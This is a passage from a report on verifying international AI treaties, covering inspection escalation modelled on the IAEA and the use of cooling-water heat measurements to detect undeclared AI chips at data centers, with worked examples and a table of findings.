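In the hypothetical country, inspectors could visit all 103 flagged buildings and would probably find most or all of the hidden sites. A one-in-36 chance can therefore justify a visit, though not an accusation, as long as visits are cheap and the agreement allows enough of them. If the agreement allowed only ten visits a year, inspectors would need a second sign before visiting a building.

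Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA combines tips from national intelligence agencies with its own information to identify a suspect site, then investigates it. Wasil and colleagues write that the IAEA also uses satellite images to plan inspections.

The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened it because Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Baker found no known major failures under the stronger agreements, which make it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site. Undiscovered violations would not appear in that record, but the history suggests that inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites as well as better images.

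Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings by first asking for clarification, then investigating the specific site or organisation, and then using more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. At a site with suspicious coolers, they could begin by asking for the equipment list and a year of meter readings to compare with archived images. Baker and colleagues also note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

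### Measuring the heat on site

Inspectors who can enter the computer rooms may simply see the AI chips. If the operator refuses to open the rooms to protect trade secrets, inspectors can measure the heat in the pipes outside them, using the first section's formula for cooling water. A flow of one cubic metre a second that warms by 10 K carries

1,000 × 4,180 × 1 × 10 ≈ 42 MW

Nuclear engineers use the same principle to calibrate a reactor's power. Thermal methods remain the standard for this, according to Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026). Al Anid (2025) writes in *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR* that measuring a reactor's power accurately is essential for complying with IAEA safeguards.

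Suppose an operator declares 60 MW of electricity for an ordinary data center. The main cooling loop carries 1.2 cubic metres of water a second and warms by 10 K, so it removes 50 MW of heat. A colder loop carries 0.3 cubic metres a second and warms by 6 K, so it removes another 7.5 MW. Transformers and other equipment could release the remaining 2 MW or so directly into the air, so the measurements are consistent with the declaration. If the main loop carried 1.6 cubic metres a second instead, the total would be 74 MW. At least 14 MW would have to come from undeclared electricity or another source of heat. That much electricity could run about 9,000 H100s and their cooling.

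A match would not show that the servers are ordinary. The check is most useful when inspectors do not trust the electricity meter, or when they need to learn which building in a large plant produces the heat.

The meters belong on the main supply and return pipes of every loop, close to where the pipes leave the computer rooms and before any branch. If the site has chillers, the meters should be on the side facing the computers, because the water or air on the other side also carries the compressors' heat. An ultrasonic flow meter can clamp onto the outside of a pipe without cutting it, but the meter needs a long straight stretch of pipe to read reliably. A site that cools its servers only with outside air has no such pipes. The air moves unevenly through many openings, so a trusted electricity meter would be more accurate there.

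A bypass pipe could carry warm water away before it reaches the meter, so the measured total would leave out its heat. Inspectors can look for one by following the pipes, adding up the flows in all the branches, and comparing the measured heat with the number of coolers running outside. Baker and colleagues suggest adopting the IAEA practice of checking a building's design during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easier to find. A pipe that lets some water skip the servers but still pass through the meter is less of a problem, because it raises the flow and lowers the temperature rise, so the calculated heat stays the same.

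The temperature rise is often the largest source of error because it is a small difference between two readings. Suppose the flow meter is accurate to 2% and each thermometer to 0.1 K. If these errors are independent, the heat measurement is accurate to about 2.4% at a rise of 10 K but only to about 7.3% at 2 K. At a 100 MW site, those errors equal the power used by about 1,500 and 4,500 H100s with their cooling. Inspectors can reduce the error by swapping the two thermometers and averaging the results, which cancels any constant difference between them. They also need to sample the liquid, because antifreeze lowers its heat capacity.

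A single day's measurement is not enough, because the operator could store some heat in a tank or switch off hidden chips before the visit. Sealed meters that stay in place for several months would make both much harder. If the pumps and coolers could handle twice the measured heat, inspectors should also ask what the spare capacity is for.

### What to do with each finding

| Finding | What it supports | Next step |
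|---|---|---|
| Large coolers and nothing else unusual | The building is one of many candidates, most of them innocent | Check archived images and the stated use |
| Coolers that are warm on several calm nights | The site is running, but its use is unknown | Estimate the cooling capacity and seek power or water records |
| Far more cooling or power than the stated use needs | The stated use is probably false or incomplete; AI is one explanation | Ask the operator to explain, then request a visit |
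| The same mismatch, plus evidence of AI chips | There is a strong case for an undeclared AI site | Visit at short notice and ask to see the computer rooms |
| Measured heat above declared power by more than the error | The site has an undeclared source of power or heat | Trace the pipes and cables and search the buildings they serve |
| No unusual cooling in view | A large site with exposed coolers is unlikely; a small or well-hidden one remains possible | Rely on chip records, electricity data and informants |
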